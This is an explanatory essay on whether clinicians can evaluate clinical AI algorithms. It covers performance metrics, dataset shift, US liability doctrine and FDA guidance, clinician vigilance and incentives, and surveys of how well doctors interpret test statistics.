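# Can clinicians judge clinical AI algorithms? Competence, incentives and the disclosure of performance information

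## Background: what evaluating a clinical algorithm involves

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation for a clinician. Such software developed from the point scores that doctors add up on paper. Most current algorithms come from machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from the records of past patients. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive software of this kind in their electronic health records, though some of it was for billing and scheduling rather than care. All such software makes errors, and hospitals and regulators usually rely on the clinician who reads the output to notice when an algorithm is poor overall or wrong for a particular patient.

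Clinical algorithms differ in what they show that clinician. An image reader takes a scan or a photograph and returns a finding. In an emergency department, for example, it may look for bleeding on head CT scans so that a radiologist sees the suspicious ones first. A sepsis risk score runs in the background of the health record. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders to estimate the chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and alerts the ward when the estimate passes a set level. A language model asked for a diagnosis has no such fixed task. A doctor types in a description of the case and gets back prose, often a list of candidate diagnoses with reasons. In the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals reported generative AI in the health record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative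 AI by end of 2025*, though that figure covers all generative AI, not only tools for diagnosis.

### Four judgments under one word

Evaluating an algorithm can mean deciding whether to buy it, how far to trust it in general, whether to accept its output for a particular patient, or whether it still works a year later. Different people usually make these judgments, and they need different things to make them well.

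The institution decides which algorithms to buy. In the 2024 survey of US hospitals, 66% said a special committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive algorithms, and 60% named heads of departments (most hospitals named more than one body). Few outside standards govern the choice. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes adoption as a matter of local procurement in which each organisation makes the main decisions on validation and oversight. Doctors can bypass this step by using their phones to consult a language model that no committee has evaluated.

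Each clinician works out how far to trust the tool in general from published studies, from colleagues and from what it has got right or wrong on their own shifts. Even a sound belief about its track record may not be enough to judge whether the tool is right in the next case.

The treating clinician has to judge that next case. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the algorithm's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Health Education England, then the training body of England's National Health Service, gives an example in its guidance on confidence in AI. An algorithm uses a man's scan and demographic details to give him a high risk score for prostate cancer, which contradicts his doctor's own impression. The man takes an unusual drug that may change how his prostate looks on imaging, and the algorithm did not take this into account. His doctor therefore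 has good reason to discount the score, whatever the algorithm's average accuracy. Some experts Health Education England interviewed proposed treating the output like a report from an outside specialist, who also has only part of the information about the patient.

The hospital's committee or its informatics staff are nominally responsible for checking whether the tool still works a year later, but in practice nobody may be doing it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that algorithms deteriorate, and most could describe a failure, but they had usually discovered it by chance. One recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the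 data made no sense. The study recruited interviewees through personal contacts and academic websites, and all of them were involved in research, so hospitals without such people may well monitor their algorithms less.

### What the performance figures mean

Most clinical algorithms produce a number for each patient, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the algorithm flags the patient. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, and specificity is the share of patients without it who are not. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

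ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer (a sensitivity of 95%) and did not flag 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours (a specificity of 64%).

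A surgeon seeing a flagged patient needs to know how likely the patient is to have cancer, and neither figure measures this. Sensitivity is calculated from patients whose diagnosis is already known, and the surgeon does not yet know this patient's diagnosis. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so its positive predictive value was 72%.

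Statistics alone cannot determine where the threshold should be. A clinician who chooses a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. When clinicians from several countries discussed what they would accept, their thresholds ranged from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). Two surgeons can therefore agree on every fact about ADNEX and still disagree about whether it flags too many patients.

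Developers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91, but the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. They also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the AUC ignores how much harm the errors do.

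Calibration, one of the things the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% have the condition. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 but did less well on calibration. Its probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, but the women had 434, which is 23% more, and it underestimated risk across almost the whole range. Some women whose real risk was above the surgical threshold would therefore have received an estimate below it.

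These figures also depend on the patients used for testing. Internal validation tests an algorithm on patients from the same population as its training data. External validation, the harder test, uses patients from other places or times. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. Algorithms that assess skin lesions can lose more. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 international challenge in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on a familiar kind of data to 58.8% on images meant to resemble clinical variety. To know how well a tool works on its own patients, a hospital has to validate it locally.

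Language models don't fit this scheme well. A list of five possible diagnoses has no threshold, and testers must first decide whether the correct diagnosis has to come first or can appear anywhere on the list. This choice alone can make two studies of the same model report quite different accuracy.

### One tool in two clinics

Positive predictive value depends more than most people expect on how common the condition is. Suppose two clinics each use a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. In one clinic, 2% of the patients have the condition; in the other, 20% do.

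| Per 1,000 patients | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| of these, flagged | 18 | 180 |
| of these, missed | 2 | 20 |
| Patients without the condition | 980 | 800 |
| of these, flagged (false alarms) | 98 | 80 |
| of these, left unflagged | 882 | 720 |
| All flagged patients | 116 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 / 116 = 16% | 180 / 260 = 69% |

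The software is identical in both columns, but the 2% clinic has so many healthy patients that a tenth of them far outnumber the sick. In general, the positive predictive value is *Se* × *p* divided by [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)], where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition).

A prevalence of 2% is not unusual. In community screening for mouth cancer in Taiwan, between 0.9% and 2.2% of people have a lesion that needs referral, according to the studies cited in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*. Low prevalence also reduces the positive predictive value of published tools. *AETHER* describes a smartphone system that films transplanted tissue to check its blood supply. With a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.89, its positive predictive value was 0.71 in a study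 group where 24% of patients had a problem, but the projected value is 0.29 at a more realistic prevalence of 5%. For software that looks for bleeding on head CT, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates a value of about 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients, which means that about 39% to 50% of alarms are false.

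A published figure therefore does not apply to every clinic. Positive predictive value depends on the population in which it was measured. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between populations. The table holds them constant, but they too can change when a clinic's patients have milder or more varied disease than those in the study.

The table also suggests that experience can mislead clinicians about a tool's accuracy. In the 2% clinic, 98 of the 116 alarms are false. A doctor there could easily conclude that the tool is broken, or that its maker exaggerated, even though it is performing as advertised. A real decline in performance would be much harder to notice. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the tool would miss six patients per thousand instead of two, and some of those six would turn up later in another department.

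### Dataset shift

An algorithm's performance can also change after testing ends. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data developers used to build an algorithm and the data a hospital runs it on, which makes the algorithm perform worse. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Technology changes when a hospital adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and a detectable level no longer means what it did. Population and setting change when an urban hospital acquires rural practices with a different mix of patients. Behaviour changes when insurers begin to pay more for sepsis and the diagnosis appears in more records. Most shift is slow and hard to see, but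 it can be sudden. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because COVID-19 had changed what a fever was likely to mean.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed algorithms in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the software was not changed. The sepsis tool had an AUC of 0.80 at validation, 0.79 in its first six months of use and 0.75 afterwards. Over the same periods, its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen almost no change in the first six months. An imaging tool showed a different pattern, with a larger fall in AUC, from 0.86 to 0.79, and a smaller decline in calibration. Missing and late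 input data tracked the decline in calibration more closely than changes in patient demographics did. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study has one author and covers one organisation, and because an alert that leads to earlier treatment can change the outcomes used to evaluate it.

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of catching such changes between a governance committee, which should monitor accuracy and calibration, and frontline clinicians, who should report when outputs stop matching their own judgment or when their patients or practices have become unusual. They also ask whether clinicians are adequately prepared for that role.

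### Knowledge, incentive, information

For clinicians to be a working safeguard, three conditions have to hold together.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) lists the skills clinicians would need to judge an algorithm: interpreting sensitivity, predictive values, AUC and calibration, recognising when a tool is working outside its training data, checking alerts for differences between demographic groups, and comparing a vendor's claims with peer-reviewed tests. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou presents the framework built on this list as a hypothesis and notes that no validated test of these skills exists yet. Health Education England's interviewees thought that most healthcare workers do not know enough to ask meaningful questions about how an algorithm works, though this is expert opinion rather than a measurement of what those workers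 know.

Clinicians also need an incentive to check an algorithm. Checking takes time out of a clinic or a shift, and most of the benefit goes to patients, many of whom the clinician will never meet. Institutions may even have reasons not to check. Owens and colleagues note that they are not always liable for harms they can claim never to have known about.

Clinicians also need performance information: how often the algorithm is right and wrong, for whom, and how this was tested. The developer holds much of this information. Some reaches users through model cards, short standard documents that describe an algorithm's purpose, training data, performance and limits. The positive predictive value among a clinic's own patients, which is the figure that matters most to that clinic, may not exist until someone there measures it.

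Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. A model card is little help to readers who think an AUC of 0.91 means that 91% of patients get the right answer, and those who understand the figure may not have time to read the card. How much each condition matters also depends on the judgment being made. A purchasing committee almost always needs external validation and calibration data, whereas the doctor with the prostate patient mainly needed to know what the algorithm had taken into account.

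## Legal and economic theory: the arguments for and against relying on clinicians

The case for relying on clinicians starts with what they know about the patient. An algorithm works from whatever the record or the scan contains, and a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions. DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), which the Digital Medicine Society prepared for an American Medical Association meeting on the physician's role, argues that diagnosis and treatment usually involve incomplete or conflicting information, which current AI systems handle unreliably. A physician therefore has to decide how much weight an output deserves in each case. (A doctors' association has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.)

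Clinicians also owe the patient a legal duty of care, so an identifiable person is accountable for the decision. Judging fallible products is already part of their work. Doctors prescribe drugs that help only some patients, and they order blood tests knowing that some positive results are false. On this view, an algorithm is another fallible product for them to judge.

The comparison with drugs is a little too favorable to algorithms. Before a doctor can prescribe a new drug, its manufacturer must convince a regulator with clinical trials, so the doctor only decides whether it suits the patient. Many algorithms reach the ward without any comparable test.

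### The learned intermediary doctrine

US law builds on this view of the clinician in at least two places. The older is the learned intermediary doctrine, which determines whom a manufacturer must warn about a product's risks. A drug company meets this duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and patients who never heard the warnings cannot sue the company for failing to warn them. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* lists the premises: physicians have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, they have a direct relationship with the patient, and they are best placed to give personal advice. The clinician must then pass the warning on, and patients enforce that duty through malpractice law.

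Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1974 federal appeals decision, for the classic form of the learned intermediary doctrine. But the manufacturer lost that case. A nurse at a public clinic had given a baby oral polio vaccine, and no doctor had considered whether it suited the child, so the court found no intermediary to rely on. The manufacturer's protection therefore depends on someone making an individual judgment.

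Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect a software developer when the algorithm sits in the health record and a physician decides what to do with its advice. The doctrine loses its basis when a chatbot advises the patient directly. In a 2018 case described in *Machine learning in medicine*, a doctor followed a decision-support program's recommendation and prescribed two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for the patient, who died. A medical expert argued that the doctor had failed to act as a learned intermediary between the program and the patient. The trial court found that the expert knew too little about programming and ruled for both the doctor and the software company, but an appeal succeeded.

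Critics argue that the doctrine's premises do not hold for AI. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, points out that the doctrine presumes a doctor who can turn general warnings into a judgment about one patient. When a language model invents a fluent chain of evidence, the doctor is in a worse position than the developer to detect it. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects more injured patients to go without compensation where courts defer to physician expertise and to regulators' decisions. The doctrine allocates responsibility, and courts adopted it without measuring whether doctors can evaluate software, so it is not evidence that they can.

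### The review test in the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 relies on clinicians more heavily, because it lets their review take the place of a regulator's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Under the Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a monitoring system.
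2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

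The first condition keeps software that analyzes medical images under FDA regulation, however well that software explains its results. The fourth condition, the review test, therefore matters for software that works from the patient's record, such as a tool that ranks treatments for kidney disease.

FDA (2022) recommended that developers seeking to pass the test state the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and the clinical studies for a professional to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The output should identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the test in other ways.

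In one of the FDA's examples of software that fails the standard, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program fails because the professional cannot tell which information from the record it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

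FDA (2026) revised this guidance in January. The two texts differ as follows.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent decisions | Excluded under conditions 3 and 4 | Excluded under condition 4 |
| One specific recommendation | Fails condition 3 | Still fails condition 3, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
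| Risk score for a disease | Fails condition 3 | Blanket statement removed; a score for future cardiovascular events is now an example of non-enforcement, but a prediction for the next 24 hours remains a device |
| Account of how the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user, which could include the logic |
| Account of data and validation results | Recommended | Recommended |

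Law firms have described the change on urgency slightly misleadingly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA removed the limit from condition 3 and added it to condition 4. But the 2022 text already stated under condition 4, in the same words as the revised guidance, that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The material that moved to condition 4 is the FDA's discussion of automation bias (following a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should have led to rejecting it). Covington is right that the practical position on urgent software has not changed, so a sepsis alert, for example, is still a device.

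The FDA's treatment of single recommendations changed more. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that a clinician shown one answer, rather than a list of options, is more likely to accept it without considering other information. In its 2026 discussion of automation bias, the FDA kept the warning about urgency but dropped the one about single answers. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

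In both versions, the test concerns what the developer intends and what the software discloses. Developers do not have to show that clinicians given this information catch the software's errors, although the FDA says some may need to run usability tests. In several examples, the FDA states that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying studies. For exempt software, much of the patient's protection depends on that expectation being correct.

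### Opacity

The first argument against relying on clinicians is that they can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made "black-box medicine" a familiar term in a 2015 article of that name. He meant the use of opaque computational models to make healthcare decisions. A model may be opaque because its developer keeps it secret, or because machine learning has found a relationship among so many variables that nobody can state it in a form a doctor could check against medical knowledge. Disclosure can remove the first kind of opacity but not necessarily the second.

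Opacity matters more because software repeats its errors. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* draws on Price to argue that a faulty algorithm can affect thousands of patients, whereas one physician's mistake usually harms one. It also cites a survey in which only two of 29 chief medical officers reported no malfunctions in their institution's decision-support software. The survey was small and covered malfunctions of any kind, so it is weak evidence of how often patients were harmed.

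In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to the general worry about opacity. He argued that medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Many treatments with a convincing rationale, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that demanding careful tests of accuracy for a defined use serves patients better than demanding an explanation.

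This argument seems right as an answer to the claim that clinicians should never use what they can't explain, but it is weaker as a defence of leaving evaluation to them, for two reasons.

One difference between algorithms and drugs is that an algorithm's accuracy may change, because of dataset shift, when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or acquires rural practices, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. A test of an algorithm therefore goes out of date in a way that a trial of aspirin mostly doesn't, so someone has to keep testing the algorithm.

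Average accuracy can also conceal a dangerous exception. In 2015 Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and his colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them that treatment. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules that one version of the model had learned. A supporter of London can answer that predicting deaths under existing care is a different use from deciding who needs care, and that a proper test of the second use would have exposed the fault. But such a test needs a trial or a careful pilot, which a doctor reading the model's output could not carry out.

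Price and London are closer than they first appear. If nobody can check an algorithm's reasoning, confidence in it has to come from testing, and Price too looked to validation and oversight by regulators and health institutions. They still disagree about individual cases. A doctor can learn from test results how often the algorithm is right, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. To judge that, the doctor needs at least to know which facts the algorithm took into account, even if the calculation remains obscure.

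### Vigilance

Even if an algorithm were transparent, a clinician would still have to pay attention to it in every case. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a commentary in JAMA, argue that human vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and that designers should build systems that support it better. They argue from a known human weakness and do not measure it themselves.

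The difficulty gets worse as algorithms improve. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians may become less watchful if an AI model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors that do occur. Each correct output a doctor checks gives them less reason to expect that checking the next one will find an error.

A better algorithm can improve care even if it makes clinicians less alert. In a hypothetical example, one algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and its alert users catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of patients get a wrong answer. A better algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases and its complacent users catch only 20% of the errors, so 1.6% of patients get a wrong answer. But clinicians now catch only 0.4 errors per hundred patients, down from six, so a regulator who relies on them as a second line of defence would gain little protection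 from them.

Clinicians can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Suppose an algorithm is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects two of the five errors but overrules four of the correct answers leaves only 93 correct. According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay of August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, keeping humans in place to correct it probably makes the results worse. Its writers include a venture capitalist and the chief executive of a health technology company, as eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* points out. The argument relies heavily on the AI being consistently better. An algorithm can be better than doctors on average and still be wrong about a recognisable group, such as men taking a drug that changes how the prostate looks on a scan. The clinician's value depends on recognising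 that group while leaving the other answers alone, and we can't determine from theory alone how often clinicians manage this.

### Evaluation as a public good

Even a clinician with the skill and attention to evaluate an algorithm may have no reason to do it. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. A finding that a sepsis score performs badly on surgical patients is close to a public good, because once one doctor has established it and told the others, everybody on the wards can use it.

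Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician needs 5 hours to review an algorithm properly, which involves finding the studies, reading them and comparing the study patients with the hospital's own. The review then saves that clinician the equivalent of 1 hour, mostly because they pursue fewer false alarms. Each clinician would lose 4 hours overall by doing the review, so each sensibly decides not to. But one review would also save 200 colleagues an hour each, so the hospital forgoes 201 hours of benefit to avoid 5 hours of work.

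Raising the personal benefit does not entirely solve this. If the review saved each clinician 6 hours, each would benefit from doing it alone, but would benefit more from waiting for someone else to do it. Someone would also have to repeat the review periodically because of dataset shift.

The illustration counts only hours, so it leaves out other reasons some doctors review algorithms, such as curiosity, the chance to publish, or concern for patients they will never meet. It also assumes that colleagues hear about the review and trust it, so it may overstate the total benefit. Even with these limitations, there is still a gap between the time a review takes the reviewer and its value to everyone.

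Clinicians also face an incentive problem when they judge a single output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who sees a benign thyroid cyst on ultrasound while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. This gives the doctor a personal reason to accept the flag, even though the patient bears most of the burden of a needless biopsy.

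### How long it takes to notice a decline

Another obstacle for willing clinicians is that they see too few cases. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so that it misses two in five patients with the condition instead of one in five. How many such patients must someone follow to detect this serious decline?

The usual calculation fixes two risks. A two-sided 5% test accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. The number of true cases needed is then approximately

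*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two chosen risks. A clinician who sees 10 patients with the condition a year would need more than three and a half years to see enough patients, while a hospital that sees 400 a year would need about a month. These caseloads are illustrative, and the two times differ only because one caseload is forty times the other.

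A clinician's impressions from a single year are not much use for detecting the decline. With 10 true cases a year, the clinician should expect two misses before the decline and four after it. If sensitivity has not changed, there is still a 12% chance of four or more misses in a year. If it has fallen to 60%, there is a 17% chance of two or fewer, which would look like an ordinary year.

No individual clinician could detect a smaller decline. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 530 true cases, which this clinician would see in 53 years and the hospital in 16 months.

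The calculation also overstates the clinician's ability to detect a problem, because it assumes that somebody learns the outcome for every patient, and a doctor may never hear about patients whom another department diagnoses later. If the hospital repeated the 5% test every month on new patients, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold and therefore more cases. These difficulties don't apply to gross failures, such as a score that is identical for every patient on the ward, which a doctor can notice without seeing 36 cases.

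### Evaluation by institutions

The natural reply is that institutions should evaluate the algorithms. A hospital can pay for one 5-hour review that benefits all 201 clinicians. It can also pool their cases. If 40 clinicians each see 10 patients a year, for example, the hospital may have 400 to learn from.

*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece by a company founder in The Regulatory Review, argues that limited use at the bedside is no reason to abolish federal disclosure rules, because the rules existed mainly to help hospital purchasers and quality committees compare vendors and audit algorithms. AHRQ likewise advises institutions to monitor performance themselves and compare it with the vendor's figures. According to a Stanford Medicine summary (2025), the JAMA Summit report *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), which London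 co-authored, calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility, and for better tools to help health systems measure AI's effects.

The reply is persuasive that institutions are better placed to handle purchasing and monitoring, but it doesn't show that they actually do this work. Institutions also face the same problems to a lesser degree. A hospital with 40 true cases a year needs about 11 months to detect the fall from 80% to 60%. Hospitals can also wait for one another to publish evaluations, although each still has to validate the algorithm on its own patients.

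Having a committee evaluate algorithms also narrows the clinician's job. The committee can establish that an algorithm's positive predictive value is 30% on the hospital's wards, but it won't hear a patient mention an unusual drug or notice that the weight in a record is plainly wrong. The treating clinician still has to decide whether the output fits the patient. Clinicians also still have to report outputs that look odd, which might take 5 minutes rather than 5 hours and gives the hospital a reason to investigate before its statistics are conclusive.

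For this the clinician needs to know what the algorithm is for, which inputs it used and where the hospital has found it unreliable, and needs enough time to act on a doubt. The clinician does not need to reconstruct the algorithm's calculations or estimate its sensitivity from memory. Much of that knowledge and time depends on others. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, notes that the learned intermediary analogy fits less well when meaningful oversight depends on organisational and technical arrangements outside the clinician's control. A doctor who consults a language model on a personal phone has no such arrangements and must also do the institution's part of the evaluation.

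## Tests and surveys of what clinicians know

A clinician deciding whether an algorithm's output fits a patient needs some idea of what the algorithm's accuracy figures mean. Some researchers test this knowledge by counting how many clinicians answer questions correctly. Others ask clinicians to rate their own understanding, which is easier but measures confidence rather than knowledge. The strongest measured evidence comes from studies of ordinary diagnostic tests such as mammograms and urine cultures, which clinicians have used for decades. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value mean the same thing for these tests as for an algorithm that flags patients.

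### Calculating a positive predictive value

In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) asked 61 physicians, trainees and medical students at one hospital a single question, taken unchanged from a 1978 study. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, if the doctor knows nothing about their symptoms?

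The answer is about 2%. Suppose 1,000 people take the test. One has the disease, and the question implies that the test finds that person. Of the other 999, 5% (about 50) also test positive, so only one of the 51 positive results is correct, which is 1.96%. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, but this makes little difference. If the test found only half of the people with the disease, the answer would be about 1%.

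Only 14 of the 61 respondents (23%) answered correctly. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, senior doctors did no better than the rest, with six of 25 attending physicians and two of ten students answering correctly. The most common answer was 95%, which is the test's specificity (100% minus the false positive rate). Specificity describes how often healthy people test negative, but the question was about people with a positive result.

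With a sample of 61, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 35%, and one hospital may not resemble others. But the result agrees with earlier work. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites experiments by the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which clinicians worked out the positive predictive value correctly in only 10% of cases when given the figures as percentages, and often gave the sensitivity instead.

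### Estimating disease before and after a test

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) examined whether clinicians make the same mistake with tests they order every week, which an abstract question can't show. It surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019. Most were doctors, about half of them still in residency, and 11% were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published studies.

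| Case | | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | Median estimate | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| | Evidence | 25–42% | 46–65% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | Median estimate | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| | Evidence | 0.2–0.3% | 3–9% | under 0.05% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), stress test | Median estimate | 10% | 70% | 5% |
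| | Evidence | 1–4.4% | 2–11% | 0.43–2.5% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | Median estimate | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| | Evidence | 0–1% | 0–8.3% | 0–0.11% |

Every median estimate was too high. The survey also included Manrai's question, this time with a stated sensitivity of 100%, and the median answer was again 95%. At least half of the residents gave exactly that figure, so recent training had not eliminated the error.

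Unlike Manrai's question, this design separates two mistakes, starting from the wrong probability and changing it by the wrong amount after the test result. Morgan and colleagues measured the change with a likelihood ratio, which is the odds of disease after the test divided by the odds before it (odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability). For a positive urine culture, the practitioners' median likelihood ratio was 9.0, which matched the evidence. For a positive stress test it was 21, although the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram it was 1.0, so the median practitioner did not lower the estimate at all.

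The researchers attribute most of the overestimation to the starting probability. The evidence supports a likelihood ratio of 13 to 33 for a positive mammogram. A practitioner who correctly uses a ratio of 20 but starts from the survey's median estimate of 5% will arrive at a probability of 51%. The same ratio gives about 6% when the starting probability is 0.3%.

A clinician whose starting probability is too high would likewise trust an algorithm's alarms far too much, even with a perfect understanding of its sensitivity and specificity. Morgan and colleagues think teaching better starting probabilities may be easier than teaching people to revise them, although the necessary data are hard to find for many conditions.

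The favourable finding about urine cultures may be misleading. Many practitioners' initial estimates in the infection cases were so high that they had little room to raise them, so some of the adjustments may have looked accurate only because the scale has an upper limit.

### Recognising which statistic answers the question

Clinicians also need to know which figures count as evidence of benefit. In *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (2012), Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues recruited 412 US primary care physicians from a national research panel in 2010 and 2011 and asked them which of three findings proves that a cancer screening test saves lives.

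| Finding | Does it prove that screening saves lives? | Physicians who answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower mortality among screened people in a randomised trial | Yes | 81% |
| Better five-year survival for cancers found by screening | No | 22% |
| More cancers found in screened populations | No | 49% |

Survival rates are misleading here because they are measured from diagnosis. If a group of cancer patients are diagnosed at 67 because of symptoms and all die at 70, their five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the same cancers at 60 and the patients had still died at 70, five-year survival would be 100%, although nobody would have lived any longer.

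The physicians also judged two imaginary screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of physicians would definitely recommend it. The other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% would definitely recommend it, although it was the only test supported by valid evidence. Wegwarth and colleagues took both sets of figures from data on prostate cancer screening. Nearly half of the physicians who thought the first test saved lives estimated that it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths per 1,000 people, apparently by subtracting 68 from 99. The mortality data implied a reduction of about 0.4 deaths per 1,000.

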